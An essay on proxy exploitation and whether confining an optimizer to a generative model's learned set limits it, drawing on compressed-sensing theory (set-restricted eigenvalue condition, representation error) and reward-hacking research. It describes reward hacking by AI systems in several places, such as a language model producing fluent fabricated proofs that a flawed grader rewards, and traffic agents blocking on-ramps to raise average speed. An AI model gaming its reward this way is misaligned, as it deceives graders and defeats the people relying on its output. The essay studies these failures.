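# Does Restricting an Optimizer to a Learned Manifold Limit Proxy Exploitation?

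## Proxies, optimizers and learned search spaces

People who build automated systems can rarely specify what they want in a form that a computer can maximize. They supply a measurable proxy instead, and an optimizer searches for whatever scores best on it. The search often finds answers that score well but are bad. One remedy is to search only among outputs that a trained generative model would plausibly produce, in the hope that most of the bad answers lie outside that set.

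In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a "black duck" and then optimized the picture for brightness, defined as the average value of all its pixels. They adjusted only the random noise from which the generator starts, not the network's weights or the image itself. After 50 steps the duck was white, contradicting the prompt.

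A white duck is brighter, but the user presumably wanted a bright picture of a black duck, perhaps with snow behind it, and the score had no term for the color of the bird. The search went wrong even though every picture along the way came out of the generator. So how much protection does a learned restriction give, and against which errors?

Brightness here is a *proxy*, a measurable score that an optimizer receives in place of the *true objective*, which is what the designers want. *Proxy exploitation* means raising the proxy in ways that leave the true objective unchanged or lower it. When the proxy is a reward in reinforcement learning (training a system by scoring what it tries), proxy exploitation is usually called reward hacking.

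In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if one permitted policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

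That definition depends on which policies are permitted. Suppose the robot had to go through the house in a fixed order, starting with the attic, then the bedroom, then the kitchen. No permitted policy would then skip the attic, so the reversal would disappear even though nobody had repaired the proxy. This is why restricting a search is appealing. But the proxy gives the same reward for one clean room as for three, so a robot that maximizes it may well stop after the attic.

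*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over ordinary behavior, which the paper represents by a "base policy". When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. In a traffic simulator, an optimizer that controlled some of the cars raised the average speed by blocking the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The paper reserves "reward hacking" for cases like this one, where the true reward falls below what the base policy achieves. The definition of proxy exploitation above is wider, since it also covers a policy that raises the proxy without improving the true reward.

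### Why an optimizer finds the errors

A proxy can pass spot checks and still fail under optimization. Suppose a score is accurate for all but one of a million possible outputs, and far too high for that one. Testing it on a thousand random outputs has about a one in a thousand chance of revealing the error. An optimizer that can search the whole space will return that output, because it has the highest score.

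*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this gap for optimizers that must work from a fixed set of past evaluations. The standard guarantee in learning theory is that a learned score will, with high probability, be accurate over most of the cases it meets. The score can still be badly wrong around the best answers, which may be a tiny part of the space. The optimizer needs the score to be accurate on the candidates it will reach during its search. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) points out that, in language-model training, optimization changes which responses the model gives, and so where the learned reward has to extrapolate.

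How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. If both parts follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising with the score. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail (extreme values turn up far more often than under a bell curve) and the goal does not, a very high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from a good answer.

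The failure can also appear late in training, after the proxy has seemed reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the proxy was a language model's score on a checklist of grading criteria. For about the first 240 steps, this score rose together with a more trusted score. The trusted score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%.

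### Generators and what they can produce

A *generator* is a trained network, written G, that turns a list of numbers z, called a *latent vector*, into an output G(z). The *latent space* is the set of all latent vectors the generator accepts, and it is often far smaller than the space of outputs. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) trained one generator that turns 20 numbers into a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and another that turns 100 numbers into a small color photograph of a face, made up of 12,288 numbers. A generator's *range* is the set of outputs it can produce from its latent space. The images in the first generator's range mostly look like digits, whereas almost all possible grids of 784 pixels look like television static.

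Researchers often call such a set a "learned manifold". In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks like flat space up close, as the surface of a globe does. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that machine learning uses the word loosely. For example, Bora and colleagues note that the range of a typical generator network has kinks, so it is not smooth, and can cross itself, so it is not a manifold. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves the weaker claim that a generator's range fits inside a countable collection of manifolds.

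Natural images may not form one connected set either. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, some with more dimensions than others. If a continuous generator with a connected latent space can produce both a 0 and a 1, it must also produce shapes in between. An image in the generator's range therefore may not look natural.

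A more neutral term is *learned set*, meaning the outputs to which the search is confined. This can be the model's whole range or only the outputs the model produces with appreciable probability. The choice matters in the duck example. Stable Diffusion can evidently draw a white duck from the prompt "black duck", so the white duck is in the range for that prompt. But it is very unlikely to do so, which is why Tang and colleagues count the picture as out of distribution. The same picture would not be unusual for the prompt "white duck".

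### Hard and soft restrictions

A *hard* restriction excludes everything outside the learned set, however well it scores. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched without such a restriction, letting an evolutionary algorithm change pixels freely to raise a digit classifier's confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the classifier labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, looked for images that strongly excite a chosen neuron by searching over a generator's input code instead of the pixels. The search could therefore return only images that the generator could produce, and the results looked almost real. Keeping the code's values within a typical range improved the images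 substantially, so limiting the search to the generator's possible outputs was evidently not restrictive enough.

A *soft* restriction lets the search go anywhere but penalizes improbable outputs more heavily. It needs a *prior*, the probability that a model gives each output before any evidence about the case at hand. The *posterior* is the probability after taking that evidence into account. If a smudged digit fits a 4 and a 9 equally well, and the generator produces 9s twice as often as 4s, the posterior is two thirds for the 9 and one third for the 4.

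Bora and colleagues combine the two kinds by searching only within the generator's range and adding a penalty λ‖z‖², where ‖z‖ is the length of the latent vector. Their generators normally receive latent vectors drawn from a Gaussian centered on zero, where longer vectors have lower probability density. The constant λ sets the weight of the prior relative to the proxy.

For language models the restriction is nearly always soft, because such a model gives some probability to every string, so confining it to its range would exclude nothing. Developers instead compare the model in training with a *reference policy*, which is the same model before reward training, and penalize the *KL divergence* between the two. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between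 each output's new and old probabilities. If the reference is a fair coin and the trained policy gives heads nine times in ten, the KL divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two coins gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the penalty in the same terms as the smudged digit example: the reference policy acts as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the best policy under the penalty is the posterior.

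*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one option in between, a "quantilizer", which draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution, say the top 1%, instead of picking the single best output. With a 1% cutoff, no output can be more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so a very rare disaster stays rare.

### Off-set and on-set exploitation

The images that the classifier accepted as digits, but that no person would, are cases of *off-set exploitation*, which is proxy exploitation by outputs outside the learned set. *On-set exploitation* uses outputs inside the learned set, which look natural but are still wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flawed grader that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. This exploitation can be on-set because a fluent,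 tidy, fabricated proof is well within what a language model ordinarily writes.

Tang and colleagues draw much the same distinction for image generators. In one kind of reward hacking, the optimized samples exploit a shortcut in the reward but remain barely distinguishable from the generator's usual ones. In the other, the samples leave the distribution that the generator learned. They put the white duck in this second category. The distinction has a precedent in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but that others can be found on it.

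A restriction directly limits only off-set exploitation. It removes or penalizes outputs based on how improbable they are under the model, not on how well they meet the true objective, and it doesn't change the proxy's scores for the outputs that remain. If the highest-scoring natural output is wrong, a hard restriction will still let the optimizer return it.

Staying near ordinary outputs can also help indirectly, because a learned proxy tends to be most accurate on the kind of output that filled its training data. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues locates the breakdown in regions that those data barely covered, so an optimizer that avoids them should find fewer and smaller errors to exploit. How much this helps has to be tested for each proxy. Brightness, for example, is an average of pixels that involves no training data, and it is exactly as accurate for a strange image as for a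 normal one. The restriction also discourages improbable outputs that are unusually good. Wang, Liu and Blanchet complain that penalties of this sort "suppress potentially valuable improvement" while leaving open what the objective should have been.

### Reconstruction as a test case

Finding out how these effects balance requires measuring both the proxy and the true objective, which is possible in inverse problems. An *inverse problem* is the task of recovering an object from incomplete measurements of it. For example, a CT scanner records sums of X-ray absorption along lines through the body, and software reconstructs the image from these sums. Filling in the missing part of a photograph and sharpening a low-resolution picture are also inverse problems.

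In the version that Bora and colleagues study, the measurements are y = Ax* + η, where x* is the true image, A is a table of each pixel's weight in each measurement, and η is noise. There are fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit the same data. If each measurement averages a separate pair of neighboring pixels, brightening one pixel in a pair and darkening the other by the same amount changes no measurement. The changes that leave every measurement the same make up the *null space* of A.

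The optimizer searches for a latent vector z whose image G(z) would produce the observed measurements y. It minimizes a proxy, the measurement error ‖AG(z) − y‖². The true objective is to minimize the reconstruction error ‖G(z) − x*‖², the gap between the reconstruction and the real image x*. In a hospital, nobody knows x*. In an experiment, the researcher starts with a known image, computes its measurements, gives the optimizer only those measurements, and then compares the reconstruction with the original. A tiny measurement error combined with a large reconstruction error is measurable proxy exploitation. If the reconstruction also looks like a realistic face, the exploitation is on-set.

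Language-model research seldom has such a clean measure of the true reward. Following earlier work, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger, more robust reward model in place of the true reward in their language-model experiments. They did not train a policy on this model because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimization.

Reconstruction is easier in one way because, noise aside, the true image fits its measurements perfectly, so a wrong answer can tie with it but never beat it. With a brightness score or a learned reward, a wrong answer may score higher than the right one. For example, the white duck scores higher on brightness than the black one against the same background.

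## When fitting the proxy inside a learned set recovers the truth

The measurements of the true image x* are y = Ax* + η. Adding a vector v from the null space of A to x* leaves the measurement error unchanged, however large v is, so an optimizer that uses only the measurements cannot distinguish x* from x* + v.

With 25 measurements of a 784-pixel image, the null space has at least 759 dimensions. Many very different images therefore fit the measurements exactly, and a search over all the pixels can return any of them. A common default is to return the shortest vector that fits. This vector has a perfect proxy score, but if the measurements are random and free of noise, it keeps on average only 25/784, or about 3%, of the squared length of the true image.

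*Compressed sensing*, the study of recovery from few measurements, traditionally gets around this by assuming that the image is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, perhaps after a change of coordinates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why sparsity helps. Two images with k nonzero entries each can differ in at most 2k places, and a random A with roughly k log(n/k) measurements, where n is the number of pixels, is very unlikely to give two such images the same measurements. The standard method, Lasso, minimizes the measurement error plus a penalty on the sum of the entries' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero.

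*Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues, 2022) points out that sparsity can describe nearly all natural images, whereas a generator can target one kind, such as brain scans. A narrower set leaves the optimizer fewer wrong answers to choose from.

Bora and colleagues kept the measurement error as the proxy but let the optimizer adjust only the latent vector z, minimizing ‖AG(z) − y‖². At each step, the optimizer calculates how a small change in each latent number would affect this error, then moves z in the direction that reduces it. For handwritten digits, the researchers ran 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest measurement error. The generator's weights stay fixed throughout, and it was trained without any measurements, so the same generator can be used with any A.

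This restricts the search to images the generator can make, but two different digits in its range could still produce the same measurements.

### Why two good fits must be close together

To exclude such ties, Bora and colleagues introduced the *set-restricted eigenvalue condition*, or S-REC. A matrix A satisfies it for a set S if every pair of members x1 and x2 obeys

‖A(x1 − x2)‖ ≥ γ‖x1 − x2‖ − δ.

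The left side is the distance between the two images' measurements, and ‖x1 − x2‖ is the distance between the images themselves. The constant γ > 0 is the fraction of that distance that the measurement is guaranteed to preserve, and the slack δ ≥ 0 exempts pairs that are very close together. Kelkar and Anastasio (2021), in *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models*, explain that the condition allows two objects in the range to have similar measurements only if the objects themselves are similar.

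The condition is about differences because subtracting one face from another does not give a face, whereas the difference between two sparse vectors is still fairly sparse. A therefore has to register every change that turns one face into another, which registering every face does not guarantee.

Now suppose that x1 and x2 both belong to S and both fit the data, with ‖Ax1 − y‖ ≤ ε1 and ‖Ax2 − y‖ ≤ ε2. Three lines show that they are close:

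γ‖x1 − x2‖ − δ ≤ ‖A(x1 − x2)‖, by S-REC;

‖A(x1 − x2)‖ = ‖(Ax1 − y) − (Ax2 − y)‖ ≤ ε1 + ε2, by the triangle inequality;

so ‖x1 − x2‖ ≤ (ε1 + ε2 + δ)/γ.

If the true image belongs to S, it misses the data only by the noise, so any other good fit in S must be close to it. With γ = 0.8, no slack and a misfit of 0.1 for each image, the two can be at most 0.25 apart. This rules out on-set exploitation beyond that distance. Unusually for a proxy, the bound does not depend on how the optimizer found its answer, so searching harder cannot break it.

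Keriven and Gribonval (2018), in *Instance Optimal Decoding and the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that no method can be robust to noise and to small departures from the set unless a condition closely related to S-REC holds. If two distant members of the set have nearly the same measurements, a little noise can make either one look exactly like the other, and no method can tell which was there. The result covers nonlinear measurements too. They also showed that when the condition holds, choosing the member of the set that best fits the measurements is itself robust, with at most twice the best method's sensitivity to noise. For this problem, then, optimizing the proxy inside the set is about as good as any method, and whether it works depends on A and S together.

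### A line in the plane

A two-dimensional example shows that dependence. Let the "image" be a point (x1, x2), where x1 and x2 now stand for its coordinates, and let A measure only the first. The null space is the vertical direction, because moving the point up or down doesn't change the measurement. If the measurement is 1, a search over the whole plane can return any point with first coordinate 1, such as (1, 1) or (1, −50), with zero measurement error.

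If the learned set is a straight line through the origin at an angle θ to the horizontal, two points on the line a distance D apart have first coordinates that differ by D cos θ. S-REC therefore holds with γ = cos θ and δ = 0. The value of γ is 0.71 at 45 degrees and 0.09 at 85 degrees.

Suppose the true point is on the line and its first coordinate is 1, but noise raises the reading to 1.1. On the 45-degree line, the truth is (1, 1) and the best fit is (1.1, 1.1), an error of 0.14. On the 85-degree line, the truth is about (1, 11.43) and the best fit is about (1.1, 12.57), an error of 1.15, which is about eight times as large. At 90 degrees, γ is zero and the line coincides with the null space, so the reading gives no information about where on the line the true point lies.

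A similar error arises when the true point is slightly off the line. Without noise, the best fit is the point on the line directly above or below the true point. If the true point is 0.1 from the line, the best fit is 0.14 from the true point when the line is at 45 degrees, and 1.15 from it when the line is at 85 degrees.

In all of these cases except the vertical line, the measurement error of the answer is exactly zero. Neither the proxy score nor membership in the learned set distinguishes a good reconstruction from one that is eight times worse, since both answers fit the measurement and lie on their lines. The 85-degree line does badly because A measures the first coordinate. If A measured the second coordinate instead, γ on that line would be the sine of the angle, 0.996, and the same restriction would work almost perfectly.

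### How large the error can be

Real images are rarely exactly in a generator's range, so the guarantee has to allow for a gap. Let x̄ be the member of S closest to the true image x*. The length of x* − x̄ is the *representation error*. Suppose that A does not stretch this particular gap to more than twice its length. Then x̄ misses the data by at most twice the representation error plus the length of the noise. Apply the three-line argument to x̄ and the optimizer's answer x̂, then add the distance from x̄ to x*. The result, which Bora and colleagues state as a lemma, is

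‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ (4/γ + 1)‖x̄ − x*‖ + (2‖η‖ + ε + δ)/γ.

Here ε is the *optimization error*, the amount by which the misfit of x̂ exceeds the smallest misfit available in S. With γ = 0.8 the coefficients of the representation error, the noise and the optimization error come to 6, 2.5 and 1.25. The theorem for generators built from ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron, whose output is piecewise linear) has slightly rounder numbers and no δ:

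reconstruction error ≤ 6 × representation error + 3 × noise + 2 × optimization error.

All four quantities are lengths, not squared lengths. If the true image is in the range, the noise has length 0.1 and the search is perfect, the reconstruction is within 0.3 of the truth. If the true image is instead at distance 1 from the range, the bound rises to 6.3. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual error may be far smaller.

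The user can bound the optimization error without knowing x*. The smallest possible misfit is at least zero, so ε can be no larger than the misfit of the answer found. Guaranteeing a small ε in advance is much harder, because the misfit can have many local minima as a function of z, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. Scarlett and colleagues review proofs that, for networks with random weights whose layers widen enough, there is a downhill direction everywhere except near the correct z and near one negative multiple of it. Such networks do not generate meaningful images, so the evidence for trained generators is mostly experimental, but it is fairly good. When Bora and colleagues drew test images from the generator itself, so that the representation error was zero, gradient descent recovered them almost perfectly from very few measurements.

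The condition that A at most doubles the gap holds with high probability when the gap is fixed before the random matrix A is drawn. Someone who knew A could choose an image whose gap lay in the direction that A stretches most, and a 25-by-784 matrix of the kind used here could stretch that gap more than sixfold. Scarlett and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a guarantee for one fixed image at a time. Images exactly in the range have no gap, and a single matrix can work for all of them.

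### How many measurements it takes

S-REC would be of little use if it required as many measurements as pixels. Bora and colleagues showed that a random Gaussian matrix, whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve, satisfies it with high probability once the number of measurements m is of the order of

k log(Lr/δ).

Here k is the dimension of the latent space, and L is the generator's *Lipschitz constant*, which means that moving z by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L. The search covers latent vectors of length up to r. The slack in S-REC, δ, sets the finest scale at which the guarantee separates two images. People often shorten the formula to "about k log L".

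The formula comes from counting the points in a grid that covers the permitted latent vectors. If each of these vectors is within δ/L of a grid point, the Lipschitz limit ensures that every image in the range is within δ of an image generated from a grid point. Such a grid needs (Lr/δ)^k points, up to constants. A random Gaussian matrix approximately preserves all the distances among N points once the number of measurements is proportional to log N, which is k log(Lr/δ) for this grid. A further step extends the result to images generated from latent vectors between the grid points.

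The number of pixels enters the formula only indirectly, through L. For a typical network with d layers, Bora and colleagues put the requirement at around kd log n. These are growth rates with an unspecified constant factor, so an engineer cannot use them to determine whether 25 measurements are enough. *Subspace Embeddings Under Nonlinear Transformations* (Gajjar and Musco, 2020) removes the dependence on L and r for two-layer generators with certain smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, leaving a requirement of about k log n measurements at a fixed accuracy.

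In general, the number of measurements cannot be much lower. Kamath, Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models*, constructed a generator whose range contains very many widely separated outputs. Any method that recovers images near this range must tell those outputs apart, and each measurement carries limited information. They concluded that some generators require on the order of k log(Lr/δ) measurements, capped at the number of pixels, whatever the algorithm. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) independently proved a closely related bound. Both results concern worst-case generators, and a particular trained generator may need fewer measurements.

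A smaller k shrinks the set, which makes S-REC easier to satisfy but may also leave the set's nearest member further from the truth. *Full-Model Optimality for Tunable Linear Generative Priors in Compressed Sensing* (2026) examines the simplest version of this tradeoff, in which the generator is linear, the measurements are noiseless and the true signal comes from the full model. In this case, reducing the generator to fewer latent dimensions never lowers the expected error.

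### Digits and faces from few measurements

Bora and colleagues tested the generator on images that were not in its training data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the generator, which takes 20 numbers as input, reached the same reconstruction error with 25 random measurements (about 3% of the number of pixels) as Lasso did with 400 (about half).

Results on faces were similar. From 500 measurements of images made up of 12,288 numbers, the generator produced reasonable likenesses, while Lasso's reconstructions were quite blurry. Overall, the paper reports that the generator-based method needed five to ten times fewer measurements than Lasso for the same accuracy. When the researchers raised the noise at measurement counts where the two methods had performed equally well, the generator-based method tolerated it better.

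The generator outperforms Lasso only when measurements are few. With enough measurements, Lasso overtakes it, because the generator cannot produce anything outside its range. But these experiments are strong evidence that the restriction helps when data are scarce, since optimizing the same kind of measurement error over a better-chosen set brought the answer much closer to the truth.

### Measurements that nobody chose at random

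Random Gaussian measurements suit the theorem, but many practical problems involve other kinds. In *super-resolution*, each measurement is the average of a small block of pixels, and the task is to restore the sharp original. Bora and colleagues shrank digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 14 × 14 and faces from 64 × 64 to 16 × 16, then searched for latent vectors whose images had matching block averages. The results were sharp, and the paper's examples closely resemble the originals. The researchers warned, however, that the A for block averaging may not satisfy S-REC with useful constants, in which case their theorems would not apply.

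S-REC could fail here if, for example, the generator can produce two faces that differ only in fine detail around the eyes, and the differences cancel within every 4 × 4 block. Both faces would then have the same measurements, and the search could return either. The problem can be more severe when filling in missing pixels. If a 4 and a 9 differ only under the smudge, then A(x1 − x2) is zero although the digits are far apart, and no positive γ works unless the slack δ is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Zhao describes a face whose visible pixels fit many possible identities, so the search can return a realistic image with a small measurement error and the wrong details.

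The reconstruction can still be correct without the guarantee, since S-REC covers every pair of images in the range, including pairs that may never come up. But a small measurement error and a realistic result are no longer enough reason to believe it.

*Infinite dimensional generative sensing* (2026) brings the theory closer to practice by proving a similar distance-preserving property for measurements that sample a signal's frequencies, roughly as an MRI scanner does. *Active Learning for Conditional Generative Compressed Sensing* (2026) belongs to a line of work that instead chooses the measurements to suit the generator's geometry. In the line example, this would mean measuring the second coordinate when the line is steep.

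The original theorem also does not suit diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. They usually start from as many random numbers as the output contains, so a number of measurements proportional to k is no saving. *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors* (2025) proves recovery guarantees for some simple families of signals, again assuming that A preserves distances, and leaves open what happens when the model has learned the wrong distribution. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (Lee, Xu and Chi, 2026) proves that a diffusion model can recover sparse signals efficiently from a near-minimal number of measurements. The paper also cites hardness results that rule out an efficient guarantee for posterior sampling with diffusion models in general.

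### From matching a target to maximizing a reward

An optimizer given a reward has no y to match and only maximizes the score. The nearest equivalent of S-REC is a limit on how wrong the score can be inside the learned set, which gives a simple guarantee. The bound below is an elementary derivation made here for comparison, not a published theorem.

Let R(x) be the true value of an output and P(x) its proxy score, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every x in S. Let x̂ be the member of S with the highest proxy score and x° the member with the highest true value. Then

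R(x̂) ≥ P(x̂) − e ≥ P(x°) − e ≥ R(x°) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest proxy score in S. So the optimizer's choice is within 2e of the best in S.

Suppose the best possible output is worth 100 and the best in S is worth 90. The proxy errs by at most 3 inside S but by as much as 40 elsewhere. An optimizer restricted to S will return an output worth at least 90 − 6 = 84. Without the restriction, the guaranteed minimum is only 100 − 80 = 20, so the restriction raises the minimum by 64 while lowering the best achievable value by 10.

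These floors are worst cases, and an unrestricted search might well do better than 20. But the worst case can happen if the proxy underrates the 90-point output by 3 and overrates an 84-point output by 3. Both then score 87, and the optimizer may return the worse one.

The restriction can also lower the floor. If the proxy erred by at most 5 everywhere, the unrestricted floor would be 90, and restricting the search to S would lower it to 84. The restriction raises the floor only when twice the reduction in the error limit exceeds the value lost by excluding good outputs.

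The optimizer's total shortfall from the best output anywhere has the same general form as the recovery bound. It is at most the value that S leaves out, plus 2e for the proxy's errors, plus the amount by which the search falls short of the highest proxy score in S. The resemblance is useful, but several things that make reconstruction tractable do not carry over.

Reconstruction fits a target, so a user who knows the noise level can tell when to stop. A measurement error far below the noise means that the search has started fitting the noise. Reward training has no such stopping point because it maximizes a score, and an unusually high score may come from an unusually good output or an unusually large error in the proxy.

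The random matrix has no counterpart in a learned reward either. Researchers draw a Gaussian A without reference to the generator, and the chance that it fails S-REC on the generator's range falls exponentially as they add measurements. A learned reward's errors come from its training data and design, and they may favor something the generator produces often, such as a confident tone. S-REC would also be the wrong requirement, because a reward reduces each output to a single number. Two very different essays can deserve the same score, which is fine when the goal is to find a good essay rather than one particular essay.

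The greatest difficulty is that the error limit must hold at every point of S, so a single exploit in S is enough to make the guarantee meaningless, however accurate the proxy is elsewhere. Suppose S also contains one fluent but fabricated proof that is worth 5 and scores 95. Every honest output in S scores at most 93, so the optimizer returns the fabricated one. The limit e is now 90, and the guaranteed floor drops to 90 − 180 = −90.

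Researchers seldom know the largest error of a learned reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) instead uses the mean squared error over responses drawn from the reference policy, a more common measure for language models. It shows that the loss can be large even when this average error is small. Any selection method will, in some cases, fall short of a good comparison policy by at least a quarter of √C times the root-mean-square error. C measures how much more probable the comparison policy makes its responses than the reference policy does, so this bound grows as good responses become rarer under the reference policy. For example, if the comparison policy gives only the best 1% of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, C is 100 and the shortfall in some cases is at least 2.5 times the root-mean-square error.

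The same paper tests *best-of-N*, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's score stayed high. Accuracy fell even though every response was one the reference policy would ordinarily write.

The fabricated proof shows how this can happen. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses is the fabricated proof, and the proxy is exact on all the others. The proxy's root-mean-square error is only 0.9 points on a scale where the best honest response is worth 90. Best-of-100 has about a 1% chance of drawing the fabricated proof and returning it, while best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance.

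## Representation error: good answers the model cannot produce

The representation error in the recovery bound does not shrink with more data. In the earlier example, the true point was 0.1 from the 45-degree line. When A measured only the first coordinate, the best fit on the line was 0.14 from the true point. Measuring the second coordinate as well moves the best fit to the point on the line nearest the true point, which reduces the error to 0.1. Further measurements cannot reduce it any more, because no point on the line is closer. An unrestricted search would find the true point exactly from the two noiseless coordinates.

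The second measurement at least exposes the problem. If only one coordinate is measured, a point on the line fits it perfectly, but if two are measured, no point on the line has a measurement error below 0.1. So a misfit that stays well above the noise suggests either the truth lies outside the learned set or the search has stalled. When data are scarce, there may be no such warning. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (Kelkar, Bhadra and Anastasio, 2020) points out that a generator good enough to produce very realistic images can then return a plausible image with false features.

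*Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (Asim, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) lists several causes of representation error. The latent space may be too small, the generator may have learned to produce only some of the kinds of image in its training data, or the data may lack the kind of image the user needs. In one of the paper's examples, a generator trained on celebrity photographs removed a man's glasses and beard. In medicine, the missing feature could be the disease the scan was meant to find.

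### Where recovery stops improving

In the digit experiments of Bora and colleagues, the generator's accuracy stopped improving after about 100 measurements of a 784-pixel image. Lasso kept improving and became more accurate than the generator somewhere beyond 500 measurements. On face images of 12,288 values each, Lasso became more accurate after more than 5,000 measurements.

A plateau could also occur because the measurements still lack information or because gradient descent gets stuck. The researchers ran two experiments to separate these causes from representation error.

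The first was the test described earlier, on images the generator itself had made. Its near-perfect results suggest that neither the search nor the shortage of data was much of an obstacle for those images.

Then they gave the method every pixel of real images. The closest images that the search found still had an average squared error of 0.005 per pixel on digits, compared with about 0.009 with 100 random measurements. For faces, the error was 0.020 with the full image and 0.028 with 500 measurements. So more than half of the error on digits, and about 70% of the error on faces, would remain with complete information.

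When the full image is measured, the measurement error and the reconstruction error are the same quantity, so the proxy is perfect and can't be exploited. The remaining error comes mainly from restricting the search to images the model can produce, plus any failure to find the nearest one. Bora and colleagues assumed that this failure was small because the search had done so well on generated images. If they were wrong, the true representation error is lower than their estimate. Noise is too small to explain the digit results, because the squared errors correspond to typical lengths of about 2.0 and 2.7 for a whole image, compared with 0.1 for the noise.

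The limit also applies beyond images. *GenMod* (Wentz and Doostan, 2022) estimates how uncertain inputs affect physical simulations, using a generator built from a formula rather than trained. It beat sparsity-based methods on all three test problems when few simulation runs were available. But its latent space stays the same size however many runs are available, and Wentz and Doostan expected the sparsity-based methods to catch up at some point.

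### Allowing small departures from the range

The most direct remedy is to let the answer leave the range by a little. Dhar, Grover and Ermon (2018), in *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, search for an image of the form G(z) + ν, where ν is a correction that changes few pixels. They minimize

‖ν‖₁ + λ‖A(G(z) + ν) − y‖²,

where ‖ν‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the corrections. The latent vector supplies a plausible image, the correction adjusts it, and λ sets how much the fit must improve to justify a given amount of correction. If ν is always zero, this is the method of Bora and colleagues. If the generator can produce only a blank image, it is Lasso.

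The extra freedom requires more measurements. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guarantee needs about k + l of them, where k is the number of latent dimensions and l is the number of pixels the correction may change.

In tests with 50 to 750 measurements, the error of the combined method, which adds corrections to the generator's output, kept falling after the error of the generator alone had leveled off. Dhar and colleagues also used a generator trained on digits to reconstruct characters from Omniglot, a collection covering 50 alphabets. With 100 measurements, every method did badly, and the generator-based ones produced shapes that resembled digits. With 200, the combined method came noticeably closer to the real characters, while the generator alone hardly improved.

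Sparse corrections suit errors that affect few pixels, such as a stray pen stroke, better than errors that affect thousands, such as a missing beard. A change of coordinates might make the beard correction sparse, but Kelkar and colleagues doubt that a suitable one is easy to find for realistic images.

Any relaxation of this kind can increase the error, as the line example shows. Suppose the search can now return any point within 0.1 of the 45-degree line, and the true point is (1, 1.14), at the edge of this band. The representation error is now zero. But if A measures only the first coordinate, every point from (1, 0.86) to (1, 1.14) fits perfectly, and the search could return (1, 0.86). The error would then be 0.28, twice what it was before the relaxation.

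Penalizing distance from the line instead of capping it would select (1, 1) and bring the error back to 0.14. Once A measures both coordinates, a weak enough penalty lets the answer move almost all the way to the true point. The relaxation therefore helps only when there are enough measurements to show which way to leave the line.

### Generators that can produce every image

Asim and colleagues removed representation error by using an invertible generator, in which every possible image corresponds to exactly one latent vector. The latent space must have as many dimensions as the image, so a small color photograph of 12,288 values needs 12,288 latent numbers. Because the generator can produce every image, it no longer excludes undesired ones, and any remaining protection must come from a preference for probable latent vectors.

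Removing noise from a complete image shows why that preference matters. The method minimizes ‖G(z) − y‖² + γ‖z‖², where y is the noisy image. When γ is zero, the best-scoring answer is the noisy image itself, which fits perfectly but removes no noise. Raising γ improved the results at first, then worsened them once the penalty outweighed the data.

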